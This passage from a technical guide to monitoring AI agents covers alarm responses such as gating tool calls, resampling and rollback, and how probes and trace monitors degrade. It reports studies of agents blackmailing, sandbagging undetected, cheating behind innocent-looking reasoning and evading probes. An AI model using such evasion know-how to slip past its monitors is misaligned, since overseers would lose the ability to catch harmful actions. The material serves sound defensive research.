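| Hold the tool call at the gate | An alarm before the harness runs the call | A delay of seconds, or longer if a person decides |
| Stop generation | A score reliable enough to abandon the task over | The task |
| Resample from an earlier point | The place where the failure began | Repeated generation |
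| Insert a correction | A reason in words | A distracted agent or a changed plan |
| Fall back to a safer action | Another action known to be safe | Slower progress |

A probe takes little compute and gives a score at a particular token, which is enough for the first four responses. But it gives no reason for the score, and if it averages over a window, it may fire some way after the sentence in which the agent adopts the plan. A trace monitor can quote that sentence, which shows how far to roll back and what a correction should mention.

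### How likely harm must be

Let q be the probability that a flagged run would end in the harmful call, H the loss from that call, and L the loss from interrupting a harmless run. If interrupting always prevents the harm, it avoids an expected loss of qH and causes an expected loss of (1 − q)L, so interrupting is worthwhile when q > L/(L + H).

If forwarding the contracts is 20 times as bad as losing a summary, the operator should stop any run with more than a 4.8% chance of forwarding them. For the earlier monitor, which was right in one alarm out of 715, stopping would make sense only if the harm were more than 714 times as bad as losing the task. The same alarm could easily justify a second reading, because L would then be a few seconds of delay.

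### Logging and calling a stronger monitor

A new monitor should only log its scores at first, because interrupting the agent would hide the outcomes needed to estimate q, as it would in the labelled runs.

When an alarm calls a stronger monitor, the two monitors form a cascade, in which one that needs little compute handles most cases and one that needs more handles the rest. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, whose first layer quickly rejected most image regions. McKenzie and colleagues proposed activation probes as the first filter for a language-model monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that Cunningham, Peng and others (2025) found that such a cascade kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

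The first monitor needs a looser threshold in a cascade than it would alone, because the second monitor checks only the traces that the first one flags. Suppose the first monitor is a probe that flags 95% of harmful traces and 20% of harmless ones. The second is a language model that reads the flagged traces and confirms 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 76% of all harmful traces (0.95 × 0.80) and raises false alarms on 0.4% of all harmless ones (0.20 × 0.02). If harm is rare, the language model reads about a fifth of all traces.

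The calculation uses the language model's error rates on traces the probe has flagged. Its error rates on ordinary traces would probably be too low, because a supplier's urgent but legitimate request could cause a false alarm in both monitors. The language model can also overrule the probe when the probe is right. Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher, and a cascade that always follows the language model's verdict would lose that advantage.

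### Holding the tool call

If the probe fires at token 1,750, a monitor that takes three seconds can finish before the agent completes the call, so the user notices no delay. If the probe fires later, the harness holds the completed call for up to three seconds, which delays the agent but has no other effect on it.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that can pass a call, block it or return feedback. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the gate blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

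The harm from wrongly blocking a call depends on whether the task needed it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built to save computation rather than prevent harm. It watches agents that answer questions about images with tools such as text recognition. A small classifier reads the reasoning so far and the proposed call, then either lets the call run or returns a fixed notice that it was skipped. On the smaller of two models, this cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question. Across both models, it reduced token use to between 64% and 69% of normal without lowering average accuracy.

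The agents could skip so many calls because most made no immediate difference. In 78% of cases on the smaller model, the agent would have given the same answer, or an equally wrong one, just before and just after the call. The office agent doesn't need `forward_files` to write a summary either, so a skip message would stop the transfer and let it finish the task. But if the user had asked it to forward the folder, the same message would stop it from doing the task.

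### Stopping generation

Stopping generation is the simplest active response to build, but the monitor cannot then correct a false alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe scores a model's output as the user receives it, and a single flag blocks everything after that point. The probe's training therefore heavily penalises confident alarms in harmless exchanges.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested stopping harmful text while it is being generated. They collected 29,000 responses and labelled individual words as harmful or harmless. Their monitor scores each new token and stops the response once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k towards 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response to classify it, and it caught over 80%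 of harmful responses within their first 30%.

The table compares three classifiers built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Classifier | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on whole responses, reads whole responses | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Trained on whole responses, reads every prefix | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Trained on tokens, reads during generation | 97.2% | 2.3% |

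The second row shows the same problem as Qwen3Guard-Gen, which is also a classifier for finished text and also raised many false alarms on prefixes. The third row probably beats the first partly because the 7-billion-parameter classifier for whole responses was poorly trained, since a smaller one did better. With smaller models, reading the whole response was slightly more accurate than stopping early.

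An agent's operator would probably get worse results than these. About 46% of the sentences in the harmful responses were harmful, and harmful words appeared fairly evenly throughout, so the monitor had many chances to detect harm early. The office trace, by contrast, may contain only one sentence that clearly shows misbehaviour. Harmful responses also made up 44% of the dataset, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where harm is rarer.

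A monitor can also stop a response almost as soon as it starts. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed this in June as a defence against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer so that the model continues in the same vein. A linear probe scores the average of the activations over the first five generated tokens, and the system halts if the score is too high. The paper originally reported near-perfect results, but according to a later note on it, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical findings unsupported. The design is still plausible for attacks that determine the answer from its first words.

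### Resampling until the monitor is silent

Resampling discards a flagged trace and gives the agent another attempt. Suppose that the agent misbehaves in 30% of continuations from some point, and that a monitor with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate reads each finished trace before the call runs.

If the system halts on an alarm, it stops 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5% of runs. Another 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% misbehave without raising an alarm, and the remaining 66.5% finish properly. If the system instead resamples until the monitor raises no alarm, every run finishes, but 0.09/(0.09 + 0.665) = 11.9% misbehave.

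| Response | Acts badly | Acts well | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log only | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Halt on an alarm | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |
| Resample once, then halt | 11.2% | 82.8% | 6.0% |
| Resample until silent | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0% |

Among the runs that finish under halting, the share that act badly is also 11.9%. Resampling replaces each stopped run with another trace from the same filtered mixture, so compared with halting it adds about 7.4 good runs for each extra bad one. It is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a bad call is less than 7.4 times the value of a completed task. That may be true if the harm is a badly formatted file, but it is very unlikely if the harm is leaked contracts.

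More attempts can't reduce the 11.9%. The system accepts a trace only when the monitor raises no alarm, so every harmful trace it accepts is one the monitor missed. Resampling searches for traces that pass the monitor, and some pass because the problem is well hidden or described in unfamiliar words. Running the same monitor again on the same text won't catch these, though a different monitor could catch some of them.

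The arithmetic assumes that each attempt independently has the same 30% chance of misbehaving, that the monitor's error rates stay the same, and that its errors are independent across attempts. The first assumption is likely to be false for real prompts. Suppose instead that 30% of prompts always lead to the harmful call and the rest never do. Halting at an alarm still lets the harmful call execute in 9% of runs. Resampling until the monitor is silent lets it execute in the full 30%, as if there were no monitor, because the system retries each dangerous prompt until the monitor misses. Allowing only one retry would limit this to 15.3%.

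Correlated monitor errors don't necessarily make resampling less safe. If each attempt has a 30% chance of misbehaving, and the monitor catches every bad trace on 70% of prompts but none on the other 30%, resampling still lets 9.3% of runs misbehave. The operator needs to measure the result of resampling on whole tasks, with several attempts at each prompt, and should cap the number of retries whatever the result.

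### How far to roll back

In the earlier sampling example, the agent forwarded the folder in three of 20 continuations from token 900 and in 18 of 20 from token 1,400. If the agent resampled from token 900 until the same monitor raised no alarm, it would still forward the folder in 5.3% of runs, compared with 74% if it resampled from token 1,400.

Rolling back too little can also take more computation. The agent would write about 1,360 new tokens on average if it restarted from token 900, but about 1,810 if it restarted from token 1,400, because the monitor would reject far more attempts from the later point. A trace monitor's quotation is most useful here, because a probe that fires at token 1,500 doesn't indicate that the system should return to token 900.

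In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined how individual sentences affect what a model does later. They used a fictional scenario in which an agent can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

Replacing a sentence once often had little effect, because the model wrote the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect. An alarm on a dramatic sentence about survival could therefore send the system back to the wrong place.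 Even after a rollback from a planning sentence, the same plan is likely to return.

Some influences on a model's reasoning have no single starting point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint, kept the first part of each trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they kept more of the original reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual.

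If a planted email influences the office agent in the same way, deleting the email but keeping the reasoning up to token 1,300 would preserve some of its effect. Restarting from before the agent opened the email, with the planted line removed, would be safer. But the alarm would then have to identify the source of the influence as well as the sentence where the plan appeared.

### Inserting a correction

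Instead of discarding text, the system could add a sentence to the trace, such as "The user did not ask me to forward any files." Macar and colleagues tested insertions that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. Sentences that the model produced at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail.

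Macar and colleagues got these sentences by sampling a batch of possible next sentences and keeping those with the intended meaning. This takes more computation than inserting a fixed warning, and it may find nothing if the model rarely has doubts at that point. Handwritten and resampled sentences differed much less in their immediate effects than in their final ones. In the blackmail traces, the model changed its plan in the text around the insertion 64.7% of the time after a handwritten sentence and 67.4% after a resampled one. Many of the changes after handwritten sentences probably didn't last, so a system shouldn't clear a trace just because the next paragraph sounds better.

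A guardrail that checks a call before it executes can send a correction as an ordinary message instead of imitating the agent's thoughts. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives a prompt with the guardrail's feedback and a notice that its call was flagged as potentially harmful. The agent can then refuse or revise the call, and the guardrail checks any new version.

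*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives the clearest measure of what such feedback adds. It expresses a company's rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and blocks tool calls that break them. Agents completed 72.7% of customer-service tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it only denied forbidden calls, and 70.9% when it also gave feedback. The 1.8-point drop between no guard and denial with feedback is small enough to be chance. The guard stopped all 1,702 calls that it classified as breaking the rules. Its effect on task completion varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

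*ToolSafe* (2026) also reports better results with feedback. Sending feedback to the agent improved both safety and task completion, while a comparison system that ended the run when it detected a prompt injection noticeably reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed.

But an agent that revises its call until a monitor accepts it is searching for a call that passes, as in resampling, and the feedback helps it work out what to change. This is harmless if the agent forgot a required field. If it is trying to follow the planted instruction, it might split the transfer into smaller calls or give a more innocent-looking reason. Operators should therefore give detailed feedback on format errors but be more careful about what they reveal when an alarm concerns intent.

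### Recovering a safer action

An agent may have considered a safe action before settling on a harmful one. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to make these earlier choices visible. They cut existing reasoning traces after each step and forced the model to answer immediately. Wherever the answer changed, they inserted the new one into the trace, preceded by a marker. A model trained on these traces writes its current choice as it reasons, and simple software can extract it.

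One test of recovery used Hazardworld, a grid in which an agent collects objects while avoiding forbidden tiles. A rule-based monitor checks each candidate action as it appears in the agent's reasoning and remembers the last safe one. If the agent chooses an unsafe action, the monitor substitutes the remembered one or, if there is none, does nothing that turn. In over 80% of traces that ended in an unsafe action, the monitor recovered a safe action that the agent had considered earlier. The success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

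The increase is measured against an agent with no monitor, so it combines the benefit of recovering earlier actions with that of blocking unsafe ones. Blocking was especially valuable because an episode also failed if the agent broke the rules too often. The average reward before that penalty fell from 4.64 to 3.99, so the safe substitutes somewhat reduced progress.

The result also depends on a nearly perfect monitor. The rules classified actions with an F1 of 99.54%, which is possible when an action means moving onto a known tile. Language models trained to do the same reached at most 66% on the traces with markers and 49% on ordinary ones. A monitor for office work would have to decide whether "send the summary to the team" is a safe substitute for "forward the folder", which depends on who is on the team and what the summary contains.

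Doing nothing isn't always safe either. The office agent can leave a folder where it is without harm, but an agent halfway through moving a database could cause damage by stopping. The operator needs to choose the fallback for each kind of task in advance.

A weaker intervention is to make the agent think for longer. Cui and colleagues tried this with two models on competition mathematics, replacing the signal to stop with one to continue. One model resumed reasoning 31% of the time but never changed its answer. The other resumed 34% of the time and changed its answer in 16% of those cases. Extra reasoning time may therefore rarely change a plan that a model has already settled on.

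### How an accurate alarm can make an agent worse

Gao thinks you can't tell from an alarm's scores whether intervening helps, and one of the studies Gao cites illustrates why. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail its task, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. They then let the critic interrupt three agents, either by undoing the latest action and letting the agent retry, or by running the action and adding a warning.

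The table gives task success without the critic, followed by the best result from any of four intervention settings. HotPotQA contains questions that require several facts, GAIA contains varied assistant tasks, and ALFWorld simulates household robotics.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
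| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that intervention turns into failures. The change in the success rate is pr − (1 − p)d, so intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the break-even failure rate at 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the tasks without help, so even this disruptive intervention produced a small gain.

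Better timing would not have solved the problem. In one test with Qwen on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when equally frequent interventions came at random steps. Perfectly predicting which runs would fail would have raised success only from 57.0% to 64.7%. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have reached 68.0%, but an agent that sends emails can't run a task twice unless its actions stay inside a sandbox.

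Nearly all the damage came from interrupting the agent in its first two steps, when it often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Vasudev and colleagues recommend waiting until at least the third step. Waiting that long conflicts with the aim of acting early and would leave the office agent unprotected, since it forwards the folder in a single step. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

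The critic predicted task failure, and the study counted only task success. If an interruption stopped the office agent from forwarding the contracts but left the summary unfinished, it would count as a loss. The break-even rule therefore doesn't apply directly to misbehaviour, where preventing harm has value even when the task fails. An operator can still use the study's method of running a sample of tasks with and without the intervention, and count the harms prevented and the good work lost.

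*AgentGuard* (2026) reports such a count for a coding agent with 15 learned guardrails. Reviewers found 129 runs in which the guardrails improved safety and 32 in which they had adverse effects, including seven in which safety got worse. In 100 of the 129, the agent still completed all its harmless work. Across all runs, it lost some of that work in 55. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on feasible work after a guardrail fired.

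### Stopping early or waiting for the gate

Stopping the office agent at token 900 would usually be a mistake, since only three of the 20 sampled continuations went on to forward the folder. Letting it continue takes up to 1,160 more tokens, or 23 seconds, and no files can leave the company while the gate holds. By then, the trace shows whether the agent rejected the request. If the gate can reliably hold a tool call, an early alarm should therefore usually trigger a closer check, and the decision should wait until the call is fully generated.

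Saving computation is rarely a strong reason to stop sooner. If 1% of responses are harmful, all responses are equally long, and a monitor stops 97% of the harmful ones after 18% of their text, it saves about 0.8% of all generated tokens. Stopping early saves much more when it shortens ordinary runs, as when Boppana and colleagues used a probe to end reasoning once the answer had settled, but this does not help prevent harm.

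A check that spends three seconds reading the agent's trace before each tool call adds five minutes to a task with 100 calls. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that its probes ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. An operator could run such a probe first, so that only flagged calls wait for the slower check.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a system that checks the text at a random 20% of generation steps and returns a fixed refusal if any check fails. Checking during generation worked substantially better than checking only after the response was complete, and it worked best when the harmful content appeared. By contrast, monitors did slightly better with the whole text on the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied. An agent's operator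 can use both kinds of evidence by giving the gate the highest earlier score, the passage that produced it, and the finished trace.

The case for stopping immediately is strongest when the text itself does the harm. Li and colleagues point out that a moderator which checks only complete responses must either show users harmful text and then withdraw it, or make every user wait. The same problem arises when a reply reveals an access token one character at a time, because the reader has the token by the time the reply is complete. The case is also strong for actions that bypass the gate, such as commands an agent can run freely inside its sandbox, because there is no later point at which to decide whether to allow them.

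## Checking that the monitor still works when prompts, attacks or models change

A monitor's test results hold only for the prompts, attacks and model in the test. Suppose an operator trained the office agent's monitor in spring. By autumn, planted emails may use new wording, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the new model may write 50 tokens of reasoning instead of 2,000. The monitor will keep producing scores after any of these changes, so the operator won't notice a failure unless they test for it.

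### The same request in different words

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes that read one activation, at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Each of three open models had its own probe, trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda tested the probes on harmful requests in two versions, plain and disguised with published jailbreak templates (texts designed to get past a model's safety training), and on harmless questions from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous.

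| Model | Harmless questions flagged | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo3-7B | 36.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 94.6% | 86.9% |

A lower threshold would catch more disguised requests, but the probes already flag far too many harmless questions. Making the probe 16 times wider raised detection of disguised requests to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

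The probes had missed evidence from earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all of them the same probe fired on the request's tokens, but the score had dropped again by the last token. Taking the highest score over all tokens caught every disguised request but also flagged every XSTest question. An operator therefore can't turn a last-token probe into a live monitor just by running it at every position.

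Doda did better by scoring the whole sequence of activations. This method compresses each activation to 64 numbers and fits two simple sequence models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. For a new prompt of T tokens, the score is (1/T)·[log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]. The method caught 652 of the 696 disguised requests that the last-token probes had missed and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions.

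Those false-alarm rates are still too high for automatic stopping. The test sets also contained no harmless requests in the same templates, so the sequence model may partly be detecting the template. An operator's test set should therefore have four versions of each case: harmful and harmless, each in plain and disguised wording. The monitor depends on wording if recall falls when harmful cases are disguised, and it is reacting to the disguise itself if false alarms rise when harmless cases are disguised.

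### Attacks that were absent from training

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes only on AgentDojo runs with no attacker, then tested whether the probes could still detect wrong tool calls during an attack. A call counts as wrong if it doesn't match the benchmark's reference, for example because the tool or an argument differs. The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the last token before the call.

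For comparison, they measured the entropy of the call's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Each table cell gives the probe's AUROC first, then the AUROC for entropy.

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
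| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly affected the probes. Only the system-override attack lowered their scores on all three models. Under that attack, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B did no better than chance. Entropy and two other measures of uncertainty all beat it there, and these were the only differences that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

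The probes were weak even without an attack, perhaps because they read a single token and had only 1,027 training records across the three models. The study is therefore stronger evidence that one kind of attack can break a probe than that attacks generally do. Entropy is unavailable until the model has written the call, so it can help an action gate but can't give an earlier warning. Operators would do better to report recall separately for each type of attack, because an average over the three would have hidden the attack that broke the probe.

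### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to the activations of one particular model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and retested the unchanged probes. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with small adapters, either on the original model (LoRA) or on a quantised copy (QLoRA). Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

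| Update | Tests with a big drop | Tests ending with AUROC below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar but safe ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on Qwen2.5-3B, where ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals and far less after quantisation alone.

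AUROC can miss a worse problem, a rise in false alarms. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but harmless cases that were just below the threshold now cross it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this across 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then kept the probe and threshold fixed.

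When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-trained version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Recall nearly doubled, from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts also scored higher. Updating the instruction-trained model from version 0.1 to 0.2 cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier rate and halved recall from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again barely changed.

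Across 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. Most of the large changes came when a base model became an instruction-trained one, an update that an agent's operator rarely faces. In the eight tests that started and ended with an instruction-trained model, the rate more than doubled once, fell sharply once and stayed within a factor of two in the other six. An operator can't predict which of these will happen. Fine-tuning for safety may be especially disruptive. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. An operator who fine-tunes the office agent to ignore planted requests could therefore break the monitor meant to detect them.

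### What to recalibrate after an update

The first step after a model update is to reset the threshold, because this needs no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them would cross it. This brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where they reported it. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold also identified 94% of the damaged probes and correctly cleared 89% of the others, while a rule based on AUROC identified 2% of the damaged probes.

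Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost recall. After the first Mistral update, recall at the new threshold was 35%, slightly below the original 40%. The stored prompts also have to be free of harmful ones. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful and had high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

If recall is still too low, the operator can retrain the probe on the new model's activations. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered most of the lost performance, so the new activations usually still contained the information, but in a form the old probe couldn't use. Realignment needs no labels. It runs the same texts through both models and learns a map from the new activations to the old ones. It repaired all 111 damaged probes in Duan's tests, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC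 above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one common form of realignment left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 cases, so a realigned probe also needs a new threshold.

Both studies scored fixed prompts, which stay the same after an update, but an updated agent writes new reasoning. Rescoring old traces would test the probe on reasoning that the new model might never produce. The operator should store the tasks instead of the traces, rerun them with the updated agent, and label the new outcomes, since the new model may obey planted requests that the old one ignored.

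### When the trace stops being informative

Further training or a new model can also disable a trace monitor if the agent stops writing down the evidence. The study *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at ICML 2026, trained open models with a reward that depended on both the task and a trace monitor's verdict. Honest solutions exist in one of its two environments, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, but in the other, Largest Island, the model can earn the reward only by cheating. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

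Linear probes on the reasoning activations kept what the abstract calls high recall after the trace monitor had failed. The abstract gives no recall figure or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show that the probes could run within a strict budget. The reward also put pressure only on the text, not on the probes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports a related decline in a released model. Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the difference is because Astra writes shorter reasoning traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When the two models' traces are equally long, the gap largely closes in several test environments but remains in two.

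Astra can also control its reasoning better than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave each model instructions about how its trace should look, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had concluded in an earlier study that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to trace monitoring at the time. The ability therefore has to be measured again for every new model.

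When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected, a monitor that read only the trace caught it on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that its evidence comes largely from tests like this one, in which it told the model to avoid detection. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and it found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires.

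Monitors that also read the agent's actions did much better when those actions were plainly harmful. In a test where Astra attacked a decoy server, a monitor with the full record caught every successful attack, even when the trace revealed little. *A False Average* similarly reports that a monitor caught every attempt to cheat on code by deleting the test files, however innocent the reasoning sounded. Deliberate underperformance involves no plainly harmful action. On software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system caught less than half of it, and only 2.1% when the model was told to avoid detection. So the trace is becoming less informative in the cases where an early monitor could add the most to an action gate.

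Shorter reasoning also leaves less time to detect misbehaviour. If the office agent wrote 50 tokens of reasoning and then its 60-token call, the run would take 2.2 seconds, and a monitor that needs three seconds would return its verdict only after the call was complete. A probe could still score every token, but it would give much less warning than on a 2,000-token trace. The operator should therefore record trace length and the share of empty traces after each update, and report the trace monitor's recall separately for short and long traces.

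### Probes under training pressure

Training can weaken a probe's signal even when nobody trains against the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model as it learned from a coding reward. The score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

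Training directly against a probe is riskier. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against detectors that read their activations, in a coding environment where cheating arises naturally. Some models stayed honest, while others remained deceptive and became harder to detect. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which evasion carried over to probes not used in training. Probe design may matter. Shire and Kim cite a study in which probes that score single tokens were highly vulnerable to reinforcement learning, while attention probes and probes that take a maximum remained effective.

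An operator can create this pressure by accident. If the system resamples whenever the monitor fires, and the operator later fine-tunes the agent on the runs that passed, any misbehaviour left in the training data will tend to be the kind the monitor misses. Alarms would then become rarer whether the agent had improved or had only become harder to detect. To tell which has happened, the operator needs a way to identify harmful outcomes without the monitor, for example from the harness's log, and at least one probe whose scores never influence training. The harmful test runs should also come from the trained model itself. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* cites evidence that monitors trained on cheating that a model was instructed to do may miss cheating learned through reinforcement.

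### A retest schedule

The earlier rule for interrupting a run gives a limit for automatic stopping. Let π be the share of tasks that end in harm, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate, both per task. The odds that a flagged task is harmful are then [π/(1 − π)] × (r/f). Stopping is worthwhile when these odds exceed L/H, the loss from stopping a harmless task divided by the loss from the harm. The monitor therefore needs

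r/f > (L/H) × (1 − π)/π.

If one task in 500 is harmful and the harm is 20 times as bad as a lost task, automatic stopping is worthwhile only when recall is at least 25 times the false-alarm rate. If we treat Shire and Kim's figures as rates per task, the first Mistral update lowered this ratio from 39 to 5, so automatic stopping should have been turned off. The second update raised the ratio about ninefold while halving recall, so alarms became more reliable but a run without one was less likely to be safe. In that case, automatic stopping should stay on and the gate should check every call in full, including calls from runs that raised no alarm.

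The schedule below is a proposal based on these results, for an operator with a 5% false-alarm budget per task.

| Event | Data | What to measure | When to switch automatic stopping off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model weights, adapter or quantisation | Stored harmless and attacked tasks, run again | False alarms at the old threshold, then recall, lead and trace length at the new one | Immediately, until r/f is above the limit at the new threshold |
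| New instructions, tools or chat format | The same tasks in the new set-up | False alarms and recall | If false alarms exceed the budget or r/f falls below the limit |
| A new attack, or harm that the monitor missed | The attack in several wordings, with harmless text in the same forms | Recall and false alarms for each form | If the harmless versions push r/f below the limit |
| Fine-tuning on runs that the monitor filtered | Harmful runs from the new model, labelled without the monitor | Recall of the probe, trace monitor and gate separately | Immediately, until a monitor kept out of training confirms the result |
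| No known change, once a week | 100 stored harmless tasks, and a sample of recent live tasks | Alarms, trace length and share of empty traces | If ten or more of the 100 harmless tasks raise an alarm |

The weekly test matters most for operators who use a model through another company's interface, because the model may change without notice. In 100 independent tasks, ten or more false alarms occur about 3% of the time if the true false-alarm rate is 5%, and about 94% of the time if it has risen to 15%. The test needs new tasks from time to time, because a monitor repeatedly adjusted to the same 100 will eventually fit them too well.

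A smaller set of harmful tasks can reveal a large loss of recall. A monitor with 70% recall should catch about 28 of 40 independent harmful tasks, and it would catch 22 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The operator should keep some of these tasks secret and cover each category of harm. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, a manipulated update reduced detection of a single category. Labelled harmful prompts held in reserve revealed the drop, but AUROC and the false-alarm estimate did not.

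When automatic stopping is off, the monitor should still log scores and send flagged runs to a stronger monitor, and the gate should hold every call that could do serious harm.
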